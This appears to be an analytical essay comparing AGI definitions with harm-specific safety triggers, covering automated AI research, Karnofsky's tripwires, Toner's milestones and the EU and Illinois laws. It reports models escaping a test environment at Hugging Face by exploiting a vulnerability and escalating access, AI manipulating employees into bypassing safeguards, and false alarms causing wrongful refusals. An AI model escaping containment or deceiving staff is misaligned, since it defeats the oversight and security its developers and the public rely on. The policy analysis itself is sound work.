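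To estimate the actual gain, they took the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even with a fourfold figure that they consider very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

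The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list a more recent estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, which the staff's reported gain would exceed but the surveyed workers' gains would not. Self-sustaining acceleration in late 2026 therefore looks unlikely, but the data don't rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising.

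In the spring, Todd reached a similar view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop. If AI improves only one of two algorithms that a model needs, the other eventually takes up most of the computing, and further gains on the first hardly help. Suppose each algorithm uses half of the computing. Making one 100 times as efficient would make the whole 1.98 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that algorithm could bring the figure to 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary effect a growth spurt. Some algorithms may also deliver their full benefit only on larger computers, so automated research could stall until companies built those computers.

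The feedback also doesn't require broad ability. An AI system has to be good at improving AI, which includes a lot of work that computers can check, but it doesn't have to be good at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than abilities in general. AI could then improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while still failing at messier work, and a definition of AGI that required every task would remain unmet. They add that narrow progress might spread to other abilities, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

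*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model that focuses on whether each improvement makes the following ones larger. In the model, this can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also have other sources, such as more computers. A trigger that waits for visibly faster progress could therefore come too late, or it could go off because of something other than self-improvement.

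Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on whether the growth rate of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, and Clark works for a company that is trying to automate its research.

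### Acting before full automation

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR criticizes Anthropic for focusing on full automation and overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before then. METR also doubts Anthropic's use of staff surveys, because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The first objection follows from the formula. If a model can't replace every researcher, the speed-up has a limit, but that limit could be five or twenty times the old pace.

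Without announcing that a threshold had been crossed, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Fable 5 concerning the development of advanced language models, because it worried about speeding up AI progress as a whole. According to the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company remained uncertain how severe this risk was. The newsletter accepted the model's biology and cybersecurity filters as consistent with Anthropic's views, but called the safeguards on language model development the damaging part of the company's safety story.

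Outsiders who want to set a trigger depend heavily on what companies tell them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, says that public evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking more than benchmark scores, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. A change in that share could reveal a shift to automated research even if no model had passed a test for it. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

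OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that restricting one model may do little to slow research overall. In the week after the company tightened security for work on Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

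## Arguments for and against the weakest-link rule

The argument for acting before AI has fully automated AI research also applies to other dangers. As a general argument for dropping the weakest-link rule, it has three premises:

1. A given harm requires only some skills.
2. AI can acquire those skills before it acquires the rest.
3. A trigger that requires every skill waits for the last one.

If all three are true, there can be a period in which AI is able to cause the harm but nobody has to act.

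### Testing the premises

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, the policy researcher Karnofsky (2024) assumes that AI needs only some skills to cause harm. He imagines AI that works through a computer, as a remote employee does, so he counts finding flaws in software but not spying in person. His earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes a danger from AI with even fewer skills. This AI only gives expert advice on chemical or biological weapons, but that advice could greatly increase the number of people able to make them.

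The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this premise because it didn't require robotics or good taste. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater access and moved from system to system.

Toner argues that because AI's skills arrive at different times, it could meet some definitions of AGI years before others. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the usual definitions at about the same time. Todd gives an example of this unevenness from 2026, when AI was at expert level on coding tasks that take several hours but worse than almost anyone at hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

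How long the dangerous period lasts depends on whether AI tends to gain skills together. In the earlier example, AI has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 conditions by a given year. Suppose a harm requires two of them. If the conditions are independent, AI has an 81% chance of meeting those two and a 12% chance of meeting all 20. That leaves a 69% chance that the harm is possible but the trigger has not gone off. If AI always meets or misses all 20 together, that chance is zero.

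People who expect automated AI research to fix AI's other weaknesses are closer to the second case. But even they expect AI to become good at research before those weaknesses are fixed. The time in between might be short, but AI would be improving very quickly during it.

Under the weakest-link rule, AGI by definition arrives only when the last skill reaches human level, but this delays action only if nothing else prompts it. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate thresholds for dangerous abilities, so this objection to the rule doesn't apply to their safety frameworks. It does apply to governments and companies that put off preparing until somebody declares AGI. A trigger based on a forecast of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's promise to help a rival, can take effect before AGI arrives.

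### The case for a demanding rule

Many harms require several skills, so a high score in one can be a false alarm. If an attack has five necessary steps and AI can do only four, AI alone can't complete it. Morris and colleagues make this point about catastrophic attacks, and Karnofsky concedes that a software flaw and a way to exploit it are "far from all that is needed" for a damaging cyberattack. The trial with biology novices suggests the same, since AI that writes good plans did not clearly help people in the laboratory.

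This is a good reason to require every skill the attack uses, but not skills it doesn't use. A person may also be able to do a step that AI can't, like the criminal who plans an attack and has AI write the code. Toner expects such teams of people and AI, which she calls "centaurs", to remain important in useful work too.

Defenders of a demanding rule can also point to AI's dependence on people. An AI that can't run power stations or make chips needs people to keep it going, so if it killed everyone, it would soon stop working. Toner calls an AI without this need "self-sufficient" and notes that it could dispense with humanity. Weak robotics therefore protects against one of the worst outcomes, and a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work doesn't account for this protection.

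But an AI that needs people's help could get it without their informed consent, by paying or deceiving them. Karnofsky worries that a very persuasive AI could manipulate a developer's own employees into bypassing safeguards. Dependence on people also doesn't stop one group from using AI against another. If the protection ends when AI becomes self-sufficient, a trigger that goes off at that moment leaves no time to prepare other protections.

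The next defense is about cost. Karnofsky wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a useful model is delayed or restricted. Suppose a harm would cause $100 billion in damage and a safeguard would halve its probability. A $500 million filter would be worthwhile if the harm had more than a 1% chance of happening without it, while a $20 billion delay would require a chance above 40%. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

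Demanding requirements can even discourage honest reporting. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

These are strong reasons to demand more evidence for a pause than for a filter. A single all-tasks trigger can't make that distinction, because it delays both until the same point. Karnofsky would introduce easy safeguards as soon as a risk seemed at all plausible, and keep formal triggers for measures that are burdensome or take years to prepare. Waiting can also damage credibility if the harm happens before the official trigger is met.

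The last argument for the rule is that a broad test is hard to pass by training for it. Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complain in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that defining AGI by benchmarks encourages companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful. A developer could train a model for the four tests in a Metaculus question, but not for every task people do. This argument is a good reason to be skeptical when a company claims to have built AGI.

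A safety trigger, however, usually gives developers the opposite incentive, because a developer avoids expense if its model fails the test. A weakest-link rule over every task is the easiest kind to evade, because the model has to fail only one task, and the developer could ensure that by never connecting the model to a robot. If the rule covers only the skills needed to cause a particular harm, the developer can't make the model fail without weakening or hiding a dangerous ability.

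A test can also be demanding because it measures one ability in depth instead of covering many. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest practical tests of a dangerous ability. For example, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. An AI that succeeded might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky writes that developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Limit evals are expensive, so he would start with cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass.

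### A minimum for each harm

The arguments on both sides support a middle position, which is to take the minimum over only the skills that a particular harm requires. For each of those skills, divide the system's score by the level the harm needs. The system reaches the threshold when the lowest result is at least 1:

min(score₁/needed₁, score₂/needed₂, …) ≥ 1

The invented system from the start scored 4 in mathematics, 3 in coding, 1.5 in persuasion, 0.4 in month-long projects and 0.1 in physical work. Suppose one harm consists of writing malicious code and tricking employees into installing it, and another is a similar campaign that the system must also run by itself for a month. If both need human-level skill, the results are:

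| Condition | Skills counted | Lowest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack | Coding, persuasion | 1.5 | Reached |
| Month-long campaign | Coding, persuasion, month-long projects | 0.4 | Not reached |
| All tasks | All five | 0.1 | Not reached |

If the system's scores on month-long projects and physical work doubled every year, it would reach the campaign threshold in about 16 months and the all-tasks threshold in about 40, more than three years after it became capable of the single attack.

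Whether the system reaches the threshold also depends on who uses it. A gang with an experienced organizer doesn't need AI to manage the project, so its month-long campaign requires only coding and persuasion from the system, which has already reached the threshold. Anthropic similarly has separate biology thresholds for novices and for expert teams. The result also depends on the required levels. If the single attack needed persuasion at twice the human level, its result would be 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the system would fall short.

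Experts will disagree about these lists and levels, as they do about definitions of AGI, but what a cyberattack requires is a narrower question, and security specialists can test parts of it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests using abilities that come before a dangerous one to make existing thresholds easier to apply. In the example, a score of 0.4 in month-long projects could be a reason to start preparing safeguards for the longer campaign.

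Such a rule can't cover a harm that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky suggests that later lists might include general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight, since systems with these abilities could cause harms that are hard to predict. A broad measure of ability could therefore be a reason to look for new dangers, even if it is a poor reason to switch on a particular safeguard.

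### Six tripwires

Karnofsky's "tripwire capabilities" are the most detailed set of harm-specific triggers among the proposals to replace AGI. Each is the first half of an if-then commitment: if a model has this ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. He proposed six:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
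- helping the weapons programs of moderately resourced states to match a top expert team;
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for the same effect;
- raising such a state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- doing all the work of a leading company's AI research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress by any means.

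He chose abilities that might appear fairly soon, would pose dangers that are hard to control, and could plausibly cause at least tens of billions of dollars in damage. The two hacking tripwires show why a single rule for a whole field may not be enough. One requires broad human-like skill, while a narrow ability far beyond any person's could set off the other. Meeting either of two conditions sets off the AI research tripwire, so AI could trip it while people still did some of the work.

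Having many triggers increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of six independent triggers has a 5% chance of going off for a model that can't cause the harm in question. The chance that at least one goes off is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If a developer tests four such models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. To reduce the chance for a single model to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the rate for each trigger to less than 0.9%, and triggers that are harder to set off would probably miss more real dangers.

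Requiring all six tests to be positive before anyone acts would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would miss many real dangers. If each test detects an ability 90% of the time, all six would be positive for only 53% of models that have all six abilities. A model with five of the abilities would rarely trigger a response.

In practice the triggers are unlikely to be independent, because the same team may make the same mistake in several tests. If the six always gave false alarms together, the combined rate would be only 5%. The effect of a false alarm matters more than whether the triggers are independent. If each trigger turns on safeguards for one domain, a false alarm usually makes the model wrongly refuse some questions in that domain, such as biology. A 26% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if any one of the six can stop a release.

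When Karnofsky wrote in December 2024, three companies had published detailed frameworks and 16 had announced that they would adopt something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added safeguards against help with biological weapons, and OpenAI has restricted Astra's hacking abilities. These abilities are close to two of Karnofsky's six tripwires. Persuasion has had less attention, and OpenAI does not rate it under its framework.

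The promise to delay has not lasted as well. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, later joined the company and led the 2026 revision that weakened its commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one aim of the original policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing, which didn't require the commitments to be ironclad. thezvi reports that Karnofsky now considers specific commitments a mistaken strategy and prefers aspirational goals. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found this hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's earlier paper on if-then commitments.

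This history supports the worry about credibility, but it doesn't favor an all-tasks trigger. A promise to pause at AGI would face the same pressure from competitors, probably when the commercial stakes were even higher.

### Toner's named milestones

Toner would replace the word "AGI" as well as the trigger. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, which was useful to point at from a distance. Current systems are inside it, so they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. When people use "AGI" to predict a drastic change, she recommends that they name the milestone they expect to cause it, and gives four examples:

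- *Fully automated AI research* could lead to an explosion in AI abilities.
- *AI as adaptable as people* could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- *Self-sufficient AI* would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else.
- *Conscious AI*, or AI whose welfare matters for some other reason, should radically change how people treat it.

Each milestone comes with a reason to care about it, which most definitions of AGI lack. A government worried about unemployment and a government worried about losing control would watch different milestones. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a reply on LessWrong, adds that specific terms make a theory easier to prove wrong. Its author welcomes this but notes that people don't normally reason that way.

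Toner proposes these milestones to make discussion clearer, not as thresholds with tests, and some would trigger action too late. Self-sufficient AI, for example, has to handle every essential part of its own supply chain. A weakest-link rule describes that condition correctly, because an AI that can do everything except make chips still depends on people. But people need to act before it learns to make chips. The problem with using consciousness as a trigger is that researchers have no agreed test for it.

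### Capability and deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AGI is a milestone at all. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly exploded and affected the war almost at once. With AGI, they argue, no particular level of ability has special significance, and even a very capable system would take decades to change the economy, because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize their work.

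Their central distinction is between capability, a system's capacity to solve tasks, and power, its capacity to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system. For example, an AI might know enough to do a medical researcher's job but be unable to do it because society won't let it experiment on people. Whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work therefore depends partly on institutions, and no laboratory test can settle it. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for what safety measures are needed.

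Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with Toner and Karnofsky that AGI makes a poor trigger, but their reasons could also be used to argue against early action. If AI spreads slowly and people control what it can access, society has time to respond. They make an exception for AI that improves itself. They think this improvement is unlikely to speed up without limit, but want early warning systems in case they are wrong. They also point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this risk.

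Slow diffusion is more reassuring about jobs than about attacks, because a hospital may need years to reorganize around AI, while a criminal needs only access to a model. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm didn't require a release, because the models broke out of the test environment meant to limit their power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the environment was badly designed. But the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so their capability helped determine how much power they had. Deployment matters a great deal, but developers can't always control it independently of what a model can do.

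### Laws that don't mention AGI

Legislators have regulated advanced AI without defining AGI. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, or that it is safe for other reasons. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk.

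Like precautionary activation, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Act also limits one way around the rule, which is to train a small model to imitate a large one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the computing used for the large model still counts.

Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines a computing threshold with a list of harms. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities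 and hire independent auditors every year.

The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A model can do any of these even if it can't do some tasks that humans can, such as folding laundry.

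The computing used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's abilities, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A modest model trained mainly for hacking could be more dangerous than a huge one trained for translation. Computing thresholds also don't account for the harness, which can raise a model's scores without more training, as it did for Astra. The thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now.

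Changes to existing models leave another gap. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a model for cyberattacks could take far less computing than that.

The revenue condition spares small companies from expensive paperwork, but revenue has little to do with a model's capabilities. In Illinois, a well-funded startup with $100 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents.

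Illinois lets even the largest developers choose their own capability thresholds. They can change these thresholds if they publish a justification within 30 days. Auditors check whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for its framework, so a company could probably pass with a threshold set too high to prevent the harm.
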